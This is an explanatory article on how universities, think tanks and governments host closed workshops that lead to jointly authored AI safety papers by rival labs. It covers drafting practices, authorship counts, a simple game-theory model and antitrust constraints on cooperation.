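# Neutral hosts and the workshops behind joint AI safety papers by rival labs

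## What are these workshops, and who hosts them?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, held a day-and-a-half closed workshop for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They discussed how far AI systems might take over the work of building better AI systems. Six months later, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a paper with fourteen authors, reported where the participants had agreed and where they still disagreed.

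These workshops are common in AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. An outside organisation, often a university centre or a think tank, picks a question and invites between twenty and well over a hundred people, some from competing companies. A few participants write up the discussion, and others comment and may add their names. Since 2017 the workshops have produced papers on criminal and military misuse of AI, ways to check what developers claim about their systems, and which safety research should be funded first.

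A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The host, or convenor, is the organisation that calls the workshop and invites the participants, and it usually leads the drafting as well. A neutral host is one that is not itself a frontier lab, though it may not be independent in other respects. A frontier lab and a neutral host can also run a workshop together. For example, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a group at the University of California, jointly ran a workshop on how to stop AI from setting off crises between states, which Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote up in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

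A workshop paper is a paper or report that grows out of discussions at a single meeting. (Computer scientists also use the term for a short paper presented at a conference's side event.) A cross-lab paper has authors employed by two or more competing frontier labs. Many papers are only one of these. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early and much-imitated workshop paper, drew on a workshop with guests from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. It is not strictly a cross-lab paper, because OpenAI is the only frontier lab among its 26 authors' affiliations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is a cross-lab paper but not a workshop paper. Its 24 authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and its author note does not mention a meeting.

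Most long author lists include a few lead drafters, who write the text that the other authors comment on, but papers mark them differently. Toner and colleagues put an asterisk on six of their fourteen names, for "workshop co-organizer and/or lead drafter", so readers cannot tell whether each of the six organized the workshop, drafted the text, or did both. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) identifies two core contributors and lists the other eleven authors alphabetically. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco and Trager, 2025), a policy memo from Oxford, uses one symbol for primary authors and another for main co-authors.

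A non-endorsement note states, usually on the first page, that being an author does not mean agreeing with every claim. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that "inclusion as author does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", and applied this to every author except the five corresponding authors. These notes cover different people in different papers. Shoker and colleagues added one for employers, stating that the paper's claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the note covers workshop participants whom the authors thank for their feedback.

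Many of the meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but forbids them to reveal who said it. Brundage and colleagues printed the names and employers of all 36 guests at the 2017 workshop, but did not say who had made which remark.

### The hosts

Universities hosted some of the earliest of these meetings. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005 and closed in 2024, organised the 2017 workshop with two Cambridge centres: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which dates from 2012 and studies threats to human survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. They brought together machine learning researchers and specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, a mix that no single AI company employed. Ten of the 36 participants worked for two of the organisers,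 the Oxford institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, not counting Jan Leike, who is listed under both DeepMind and the Oxford institute.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now does related work. It published a memo by Velasco and Trager on the future of the international AI summits, which lists eighteen affiliations, including Google DeepMind, Cambridge and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Google DeepMind is the only frontier lab among them.

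More than one group at Berkeley hosts workshops. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab works on technology and international security. The workshop it ran with OpenAI took its main idea from the Cold War, when hotlines and observers at military exercises helped rival states avoid misreading each other. The university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity produced *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on an in-person roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop five weeks later.

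GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, falls between the universities and the think tanks. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it was founded ten years ago, had its first full year as an independent organisation in 2025, and moved its UK office from Oxford to central London that April. In the same year, it grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40, its research team grew from 11 people to 17, and its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million.

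GovAI's calendar shows how varied "convening" can be. Apart from the party for its new office, it describes four events in 2025:

- a closed reception in Paris in February, alongside the AI Action Summit, on the part that third parties should play in companies' safety frameworks;
- a July seminar on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- a September roundtable of 10 to 15 experts, with the British Foreign Policy Group, on Britain's place in international AI policy;
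- a November event looking back on the two years since the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, with speakers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The reception and the roundtable ran under the Chatham House Rule. None of the four had a jointly signed paper as its stated aim, though the organisers meant the roundtable to inform research. GovAI influences cross-lab writing more through its researchers, who are authors on other people's projects and lead their own. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, is a corresponding author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

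CSET, founded in 2019, is closer to government. Its report on the July 2025 workshop ends with options for policymakers, mainly ways to make companies disclose more about how they use AI in their own research. Toner and colleagues also say that one reason for hosting the workshop was to open a conversation then confined to a small circle around the labs to a wider public, a motive a company could hardly claim.

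The nonprofit hosts differ more from one another. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, founded in 2022, is best known for a sign-on statement, a short text that people sign without having written it together. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one-sentence warning about extinction. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit also founded in 2022, runs a recurring series of alignment workshops for researchers from companies and universities. The Safe AI Forum specialises in contact between Chinese and Western scientists, and organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety to that end. Four of the thirteen authors on the paper by Clymer and colleagues are Safe AI Forum staff.

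In January 2025, Fathom gathered 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society in Middleburg, Virginia, for the first in a planned yearly series, and published the notes as *The Ashby Workshops* (2025). The notes read like a conference digest and identify speakers only as "the first panelist" and "the second panelist". Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, supplied organisers for the second Columbia Convening, whose proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), take openness in AI as their starting point. A host's cause evidently affects which labs come, since the 28 participants listed there include people from Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere, which have released model weights to the public, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

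Governments have started to host too. Singapore organised an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and a second in May 2026. The first produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The second produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee and secretariat include officials of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that oversees Singapore's digital sector, and staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. A state can bring together participants that few private hosts could. The 2026 document lists employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,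 Meta and Microsoft alongside employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

The hosts vary, but they are closely connected. Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, sits on GovAI's board with Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. All three attended the Oxford workshop in February 2017, as did Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director. Of the 35 people at the San Francisco workshop behind *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, ten had been at the Oxford workshop two years earlier. This helps explain how a small nonprofit or university centre can bring together busy researchers from rival companies, since the host often already knows them. The overlap also means there are fewer independent groups of people than there are hosts.

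### Eleven cases, 2017 to 2026

The table covers papers with and without a neutral host. Its third column lists the AI companies named among the participants, authors or contributors.

| Meeting | Host | AI companies named | Paper | Authors, or people counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017, Oxford, two days | Future of Humanity Institute and two Cambridge centres | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | 26 authors |
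| April 2019, San Francisco | Some of the paper's authors | OpenAI, Google, Intel | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 authors |
| Workshop of talks and breakout groups | OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face | Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | 23 authors |
| None in the author note | None | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | 24 authors |
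| November 2024, Berkeley, and December 2024, online | Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | None; participants appear without employers | *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 32 named participants |
| Second Columbia Convening | Columbia Convening, with Mozilla organisers | Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere | *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, 2025 | 28 named participants |
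| January 2025, Virginia, two days | Fathom | None; speakers unnamed | Fathom, 2025 | 180 guests |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore's government | AI developers, as a group | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | Over 100 participants |
| Two days, 20 participants | Safe AI Forum | None; two authors from Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute | Clymer and colleagues, 2025 | 13 authors |
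| July 2025, a day and a half | CSET | Microsoft | Toner and colleagues, 2026 | 14 authors |
| May 2026 | Singapore's government | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and others | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026 | Over 100 contributors |

The full pattern, in which a neutral host holds a workshop and staff of rival labs sign the resulting paper, is rarer than the length of the table suggests. The 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues has authors from rival labs, going by printed affiliations, but its workshop's host is given only as "some of the authors", and two of its five corresponding authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI co-hosted the 2023 workshop with Berkeley, and *Frontier AI Regulation* has no workshop on record. The two Singapore documents come closest, but they list people as participants and contributors,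 which ties them to the text less closely than authorship would.

Closed meetings leave few records, so most of what outsiders can know about them comes from notes in the papers, written by the people who ran the meetings. The 2018 appendix gives names and employers. The 2020 one gives only names, although Brundage and colleagues are unusually frank there about who was missing, noting for example that fewer than a third of the participants were women. Shoker and colleagues report that some participants chose to remain anonymous, and the Berkeley list of 2024 ends with "and others". Toner and colleagues describe one co-author only as a machine learning researcher focused on evaluations, without naming an employer, so the single company in CSET's row is a minimum, and the same caution applies to most of that column.

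Another gap is harder to correct for, because a table built from published papers will miss workshops that left no public trace. This may happen when a workshop ends in disagreement or when no company will let its staff sign the draft. People who drop out are nearly as hard to see. Toner and colleagues thank six people who had a large part in the discussion but could not join in the writing, and give no reasons.

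## How does a workshop become a co-authored paper?

For two of these reports, the authors published an account of how they worked. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed the Oxford workshop of February 2017, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) followed the San Francisco workshop of April 2019, each about a year later. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin were lead drafters of both. Avin worked at Cambridge throughout, while Brundage moved from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI between the two reports. These accounts therefore show how one group worked, and other hosts may do things differently.

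### The topic and the guests

The 2020 report grew out of an effort to find useful work on trust in AI development. Before the workshop, Brundage and colleagues had a white paper that divided trust into several dimensions, and they invited experts in each. Several of these dimensions appear in the final report, including third-party auditing, privacy-preserving machine learning (ways to train and use models without exposing people's data), and secure enclaves (walled-off areas of a chip that hide code and data from the rest of the computer). All three are covered in the report's ten recommendations. The white paper affected who attended, but it is hard to judge how far it fixed the outcome in advance because Brundage and colleagues do not list the dimensions that were dropped.

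The organisers of the Oxford workshop seem to have started by choosing fields of expertise. *Bad Actors and AI*, a short notice about the meeting from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists law enforcement among the invited fields. None of the 36 people on the participant list gave a police force or law enforcement agency as an employer, though some of the academics may have studied law enforcement.

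### The meeting

The Oxford workshop opened on 19 February 2017 with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics. The speakers focused on risks that had received little attention. In the afternoon the participants split into groups twice, first to work through security domains and scenarios and then to discuss defences. In a podcast interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), Brundage said that people from different fields gave "their best guesses of what's possible" and then decided which risks mattered most and what to do about them.

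Only some participants met again on the second day. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which preventive measures seemed useful and tractable, so the writers would know where to concentrate. In both accounts, this was the most direct say that participants who were not drafting had over the text. Brundage and colleagues do not record how many people voted, what the options were or what the results were. The vote presumably influenced the report's four priority areas for research, which include lessons from cybersecurity and how openly to publish risky AI results, but outsiders cannot check how closely the drafters followed it.

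The drafters did not treat participants' opinions as binding. One measure under discussion was formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. Brundage and colleagues report "substantial skepticism" at the workshop about applying it to modern AI systems because of their complexity. They kept it on the research agenda anyway and pointed to parts of a system, such as the hardware, where proofs looked more feasible. This is one of the few passages in their report that distinguish participants' views from the authors' conclusions.

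Much less is on record about the San Francisco meeting. Brundage and colleagues say it aimed to expand the "toolbox" of ways for AI developers to back up claims about their systems. They write that they discussed at length only the tools in which they had expertise and for which the workshop had identified concrete next steps. Because of the expertise requirement, the report's contents depended on who joined the writing later.

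### Drafting

After the Oxford workshop, the two co-chairs, Brundage and Avin, wrote a draft with several others, using notes from the discussions and their own research. They sent it to every attendee and to additional experts. In the notice about the meeting, the organisers had promised a research agenda "over the coming months". The 100-page report that came out a year later contained one. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which part-funded the work, described a two-day workshop followed by months of research. OpenAI's announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), puts the effort at "almost a year of sustained work". Avin presented the workshop's findings in a public talk, *Near term AI security risks*, shortly before the report appeared.

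News events during drafting also changed the text. The draft already argued that AI would let people with little expertise make convincing fake videos. Then face-swapped pornographic videos known as deepfakes became a large news story, and Brundage told Y Combinator that the authors added something about them. So at least one of the report's better-known examples came from the drafting period, not the workshop.

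The acknowledgements thank 22 people by name, 15 of whom are not on the Oxford participant list, which gives an idea of how widely the drafters consulted. One of the 15 is Ian Goodfellow, first author of the 2014 paper behind the synthetic faces that the report uses to illustrate progress in fake images. The drafters add that they will surely have forgotten some people.

For the 2020 report, the corresponding authors divided the work. Experts drafted subsections on the mechanisms they knew, and the corresponding authors led the writing, editing and feedback. The subsections then changed substantially as comments came in and the framing of the whole report shifted. With this method, a paper can have 59 authors without all of them working on the same paragraphs. It also meant that many of them had little reason to follow the other sections.

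Even people who led the work did not have to attend the workshop. Three of the five corresponding authors, Jasmine Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, are not on the San Francisco attendee list.

### Filling the gaps

Brundage and colleagues saw other gaps in the San Francisco workshop besides the shortage of women. They write that none of the participants was a member of trans or non-binary communities. People of colour were under-represented, especially women of colour, many of whom had relevant expertise on trust in AI development. Brundage and colleagues would also have liked more people from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics, philosophies and religions. They described these gaps in the paper partly so that others planning similar projects could learn from them.

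Their first remedy was to recruit new authors after one round of writing and editing. They looked for people whose expertise would complement the attendees', and 45 of the 59 authors are not on the attendee list. Recruiting did less to broaden the geographic mix, since the universities and think tanks among the authors' affiliations are all in North America or Europe.

Recruitment also made this a cross-lab paper. None of the five Google authors is on the list of workshop attendees, and neither is the one author from Intel. Four of the ten authors with an OpenAI affiliation had attended. If only attendees had signed, OpenAI would have been the only AI developer among the printed affiliations. The topic and some of the core writers came from the workshop, but Google's authors joined during the drafting, probably through other authors' contacts, though the appendix does not explain how they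 were recruited.

Even with the new authors, the group did not have expertise in every dimension of trust, so they also narrowed the paper's scope to "stay in our lane". They did this over time, especially after comments from external reviewers. The biggest change was from trust in AI development generally to verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence could show to be true or false. For example, a company's claim about its score on a particular safety test is much easier to check than its claim that a system is safe.

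This made the report more precise but also narrower, as its authors acknowledge. A developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on whether it involves the communities its systems affect, and on what people can do if a system harms them. The report mostly leaves these subjects aside. The people missing from the workshop would probably have had the most to contribute on them, so the gaps in the guest list and the narrower scope are connected.

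The 2018 report also covers a narrower subject than its workshop did. The organisers had asked the Oxford participants to consider automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the political problems of who owns and regulates advanced AI. The report clearly covers the first three, but its chapter on political security is mainly about surveillance and manipulation, not ownership and regulation. It considers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it excludes threats that arise without anyone intending harm, such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers. Many of the same people took up that race in the 2020 report. One of the questions behind it is how an AI developer can check that its competitors are not cutting corners, and it includes an appendix on antitrust law because cooperation between competitors raises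 legal questions.

### Outside review

Neither report went through journal peer review, in which an editor chooses the reviewers and can reject the paper. In 2018 the drafters chose the additional experts themselves, though the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk calls the report a "peer-reviewed paper" on its website. In 2020 external reviewers checked parts of the report for clarity and accuracy, and Brundage and colleagues state that the report as a whole was not formally peer reviewed.

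Reviewers still influenced the 2020 paper. Its authors thank 41 people by name for input on earlier versions, along with the audience of a seminar that Brundage gave at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Reviewers' comments were a main reason the subject changed from trust to verifiable claims, which is a bigger revision than many journals would obtain. But the corresponding authors decided which comments to accept, and readers can't tell which objections they rejected.

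### The author note

With so many people working on separate sections, Brundage and colleagues found it difficult to ensure that everyone fully supported all of the content throughout the writing, so the first page of the 2020 report carries a non-endorsement note. The note also defines authorship broadly, as contributing "substantive ideas and/or work", which could mean writing, researching, or reviewing one or more sections. In some places the authors used footnotes to show who was responsible for what.

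Under that rule, there could be little difference between an author, who might have reviewed only one section, and one of the 41 people in the acknowledgements, who might have commented on a draft. The amount of work must have mattered, but so did the person's own wishes, since according to the appendix, the attendees who joined the writing "opted" to do so.

The equivalent note in 2018 covered the workshop participants, who did not necessarily endorse all the findings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge near the end that "many disagreements" remained among themselves, but argue that this should not delay precautions. Neither report gives a reader much help in working out what a particular author or employer believes, except for the lead drafters.

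### Who attended and who signed

Comparing the participant lists with the author lists gives the following counts.

| | 2018 report | 2020 report |
|---|---|---|
| People on the participant list | 36 | 35 |
| Participants who became authors | 16 | 14 |
| Participants in the acknowledgements by name, but not authors | 7 | 6 |
| Participants in neither group | 13 | 15 |
| Authors in total | 26 | 59 |
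| Authors who are not on the participant list | 10 | 45 |

About four in ten participants signed each report (44% and 40%). More than a third of the first report's authors, and three quarters of the second's, had not attended the meeting. Two reports by overlapping teams can't establish a normal rate, but they show that participants and authors can be quite different groups, so neither list can stand in for the other.

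Workshop participants still did much of the work. Both reports list their authors at least roughly in order of contribution, and the first eight people listed on the 2018 report all attended the Oxford workshop. On the 2020 report, six of the first nine attended the San Francisco workshop, compared with eight of the other fifty.

Prior acquaintance also seems to have mattered. Eight of the ten people at the San Francisco workshop who had also been at the Oxford one signed the 2020 report, compared with six of the other 25. Excluding Brundage and Avin, who led the project, six of the remaining eight signed. People who had already worked with the drafters may have trusted them more, or may have been more interested in the subject. Either way, a host that wants signatures has reason to invite people it knows.

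Three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Ben Laurie and Jan Leike, attended the Oxford workshop, but none is an author of the report. OpenAI sent two people, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and both are authors. DeepMind may have stopped its staff from putting their names to the report, but the absences are hard to interpret.

That may be what happened, but the lists cannot show it. Most participants did not become authors, including many who had no company to ask for permission. Half of the ten participants who worked only for the Future of Humanity Institute or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk are not authors. If the sixteen participants who became authors had been picked at random from the 36, all three DeepMind researchers would have been left out about one time in six.

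The pattern looks stronger with the other companies added. Tim Hwang of Google and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft were also in Oxford and did not sign, so none of the five researchers from AI companies other than OpenAI signed. Chance alone would produce that about one time in 25. This is only weak evidence that working for one of those companies made signing less likely, because anyone who groups people after seeing the result can find a striking pattern, and because OpenAI was unusually involved in the writing. Going by the order of names, Clark was the third-largest contributor to the report.

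The evidence about the individuals does not settle whether there was a ban, and some of it points away from one. The authors thank Leike for comments or conversations, so he had some part in the work around or after the meeting. Krakovna discussed the report with Avin soon after publication in *Navigating AI Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode. She appeared as a co-founder of the institute, not as a DeepMind researcher. That would fit DeepMind being happy for her to discuss the subject but not to represent the company. It would fit equally well if she thought a co-founder of one of the report's funders should not also be an author. Laurie is not on the San Francisco list, but he signed the 2020 report under Google Research. Whatever kept him off the first paper did not stop him signing a later one by the same lead drafters, though he was in a different part of the Google group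 by then.

A person's affiliation can also differ between the participant list and the author list because people changed jobs before the paper came out. Michael Page attended the Oxford workshop for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, but a year later he was one of the paper's three authors from OpenAI. Hwang had left Google for a Harvard and MIT initiative by April 2018, when he joined Brundage for the podcast interview. Amanda Askell attended for the same charity as Page and was not an author of the resulting paper, but she was an author from OpenAI on a 2020 paper.

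According to the appendix, the drafters circulated the text to everyone who had attended, so the three DeepMind researchers should have had the chance to read it before publication. The appendix does not show whether the drafters offered all three authorship, whether any of them asked their employer, or what the employer answered. The three may have disagreed with the text, lacked time, or felt that a day of discussion did not merit authorship.

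## Why do rival labs' researchers agree to write under a third party?

Few of the researchers who signed these papers have publicly explained why. Hosts have written more about their own motives than about their guests', so much of the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from labs' attempts to cooperate without a third party.

### The reasons for joining

The simplest reason is that when a university or think tank is the host, no lab has to invite a competitor or follow one. If OpenAI alone called a meeting on safety testing, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind would come as a rival's guests and comment on a rival's draft. This is an inference from the companies' position, but OpenAI's behaviour fits it. OpenAI could presumably have run its 2023 workshop on preventing crises between states by itself, but worked with Berkeley instead.

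A lab that takes the lead can be accused of collusion. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic and three competitors, treating the essay as an offer to collude and a rival's reply as acceptance. A think tank has no product to hold back, so the same proposal from one would be harder to read as an offer.

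A report from outside the industry is also easier to believe than a company's own. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues cited studies, surveys and worker organising as signs that much of the public did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, norms and safety institutions, not on a manufacturer's publicity. They were arguing for outside checks on AI developers, not for neutral hosts, but lab employees who want their recommendations taken seriously face the same distrust.

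American officials expressed that distrust in 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The next month, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. Both reactions were to companies seeking a legal favour. A list of research priorities would probably meet less suspicion, even if the companies published it themselves.

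Closed meetings have their own attraction, because staff can speak there without being quoted by name. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by contributors who helped develop a bill on the subject, provides some direct evidence of this. It reports that at off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame their own companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation between labs, which few would want to do in a press interview. But the Chatham House Rule protects only what people say in the room. Researchers who sign the paper are named publicly and have to rely on its non-endorsement note for protection.

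Effort and credit matter as well, though the evidence is thinner. A lab that wrote a long report alone would do all the work, and its competitors would benefit without contributing. Under a host, a few lead drafters do most of the work. Reviewing a single section could be enough for authorship of the 2020 report, so taking part could require little effort. The credit for being one of 59 authors is small too. Most signatories were probably drawn more by the small workload than by the credit, and the lead drafters more by the credit.

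Finally, many of these people already know one another, and the rivals a host invites are often former colleagues. Gillian Hadfield signed the 2020 report under both OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Jasmine Wang, listed under Canadian institutions, did part of her work while at OpenAI, according to a note. Some co-authors later went to work for competitors. Jack Clark, an OpenAI author in 2020, co-founded Anthropic the following year, and Amanda Askell, another OpenAI author, has also worked at both companies. Elizabeth Barnes, a third, later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests the labs' models.

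Shared interests may explain participation as much as friendship does, as with the people who attended both early workshops. Personal ties are also a better explanation of why researchers want to take part than of why their employers allow it.

### What older research says about go-betweens

Scholars of science policy and diplomacy studied go-betweens long before AI labs used them. Around 2000 David Guston, an American political scientist, developed the idea of a boundary organisation, a body that works between science and politics. In his account, it gives both sides a reason to make and use something together. People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate, and the organisation is accountable to each side separately.

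One of his cases was the office at the US National Institutes of Health that helps companies license discoveries made with public money. Politicians wanted evidence that research produced benefits, scientists wanted support for their work, and patents and licences served both purposes. Similarly, a lab can cite a workshop paper to show that it takes a risk seriously, and a ministry can cite the same paper as expert advice, even if they agree on nothing else.

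The comparison is imperfect because Guston's office had formal duties to both sides, whereas most hosts of AI workshops have no legal duties to the labs. The labs' main leverage over a host is that they can stop attending.

Diplomats have a similar practice, often called "track two", a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced in the early 1980s for unofficial contact between citizens of hostile states. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War as individuals, without authority to speak for their governments. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran confidential workshops for Israelis and Palestinians on similar terms. He did not expect participants to reach an agreement, which left them free to explore ideas their leaders could not yet discuss in public.

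Kelman also wrote that participants who came to understand the other side might lose influence at home if colleagues who had not attended found them too sympathetic. A researcher who brings a draft back to the lab may have the same problem. Some participants in AI workshops also do more than Kelman asked, because they put their names to a joint text. Research on go-betweens therefore better explains why rivals talk than why they sign a joint paper.

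### A game with two labs

Signing is riskier than talking because a rival may stay silent. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to back a safety recommendation, such as testing before release whether each new model could help with biological weapons. If both back it, each gains 3 points, because both look responsible and neither falls behind. If only one backs it, that lab loses 2, because it takes on a burden its rival avoids, and the silent rival gains 1. If neither backs it, both get 0 because nothing changes. In the table, A's points come first.

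| | B backs it | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A backs it | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| A stays silent | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will back the recommendation. On average, backing it is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, to A. Staying silent is worth 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or *p*. Backing is better when 5*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which is when *p* is greater than one half.

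So A should back the recommendation only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If A puts the chance at 40%, backing is worth 0 on average and silence is worth 0.4, so A stays silent. If B reasons the same way, each lab gets 0 instead of 3. The labs stay silent because they doubt each other, not because either wants to cheat. A lab that is sure its rival will back the recommendation does better by backing it too (3 points) than by staying silent (1 point).

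Now suppose a host asks each lab in private and publishes the recommendation only if both agree. A gets 3 if both agree and 0 otherwise. A can no longer lose by agreeing, and it can expect to gain if there is any chance that B will agree. At a 40% chance, agreeing is worth 1.2 on average. The rule removes the 2-point loss that A feared, and also the 1 point that A could have gained by letting B go first.

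The model leaves out a good deal, above all that a paper binds nobody. Once it is published, each lab must still decide whether to do what it recommends, which puts both labs back in the original game. The paper may help, because two labs that have seen each other's researchers sign may each think the other more than 50% likely to follow through. But if skipping the tests while a rival runs them is worth 4 points instead of 1, perhaps because it wins a large share of the market, then a lab does better by skipping them even when the rival is certain to comply. Both labs could sign, since they lose nothing by signing, and then ignore the paper.

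The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as more labs join. If five labs are each 80% likely to agree, and decide independently, the chance that all five agree is only about 33%. A host facing those odds will be tempted to soften the text until every lab accepts it, or to publish without the labs that refuse.

Real hosts seem to publish even when a rival lab doesn't sign. The published accounts of the 2018 and 2020 reports mention no rule against it, and the 2018 report had authors from OpenAI but none from DeepMind. In the model, OpenAI would be the lab that backs a recommendation alone. It kept taking part in such projects, which suggests that signing alone did it less harm than it would in the model, probably because researchers sign as individuals and few of the recommendations are expensive.

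### What competitors may not agree on

The points in the game count only what the labs gain. If "back a safety recommendation" is replaced with "raise prices", the same table describes two sellers tempted to form a cartel. Both gain if both raise prices, but a seller who does so alone loses customers. A go-between who collects their answers in private would solve their problem. Antitrust law is meant to protect customers from such arrangements, so company lawyers worry about meetings between competitors even when the subject is safety.

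In the United States, the main antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements outright, without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors on prices, bids, who serves which market, and how much to produce. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a limit on output can include a limit on developing a product or making it available, so a joint pause in AI development could fall into this group.

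Courts judge most other agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They look at the industry, its condition before and after the agreement, and the agreement's history and likely effects. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues note that joint work can pass this test if it leads to new products, spreads know-how or saves costs. They list slower progress as a possible harm, though some safety proposals are meant to slow progress.

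A lab might hope to argue that an agreement's safety benefits outweigh its harm to competition. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price for a job, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court also held that free speech and association rights did not protect the rule.

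Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in an AI case, because a catastrophe would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. He does not think that would reassure a company's chief lawyer, who would still face years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

European Union law is somewhat more flexible as written. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. A lab that sells worldwide has to comply with both systems.

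Most workshop papers carry little antitrust risk. A list of research priorities does not limit anyone's output, and US courts generally let competitors petition the government together, even for rules that would benefit them all. A recommendation that developers delay a release is riskier, especially if staff of competing labs sign it and the labs then delay releases in parallel. Even then, the signatures alone would not prove an agreement between the companies.

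### How far the fear reaches

Lawyers are more cautious than the law requires. An article in Just Security explains that an antitrust review depends heavily on the facts and takes time, so busy researchers may not bother to ask for one. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC, which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so company lawyers can no longer point to them. In an earlier article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Felstead argued that this kind of uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety. Anthropic has made the same complaint, which the International Center for Law & Economics cited in comments to the two agencies.

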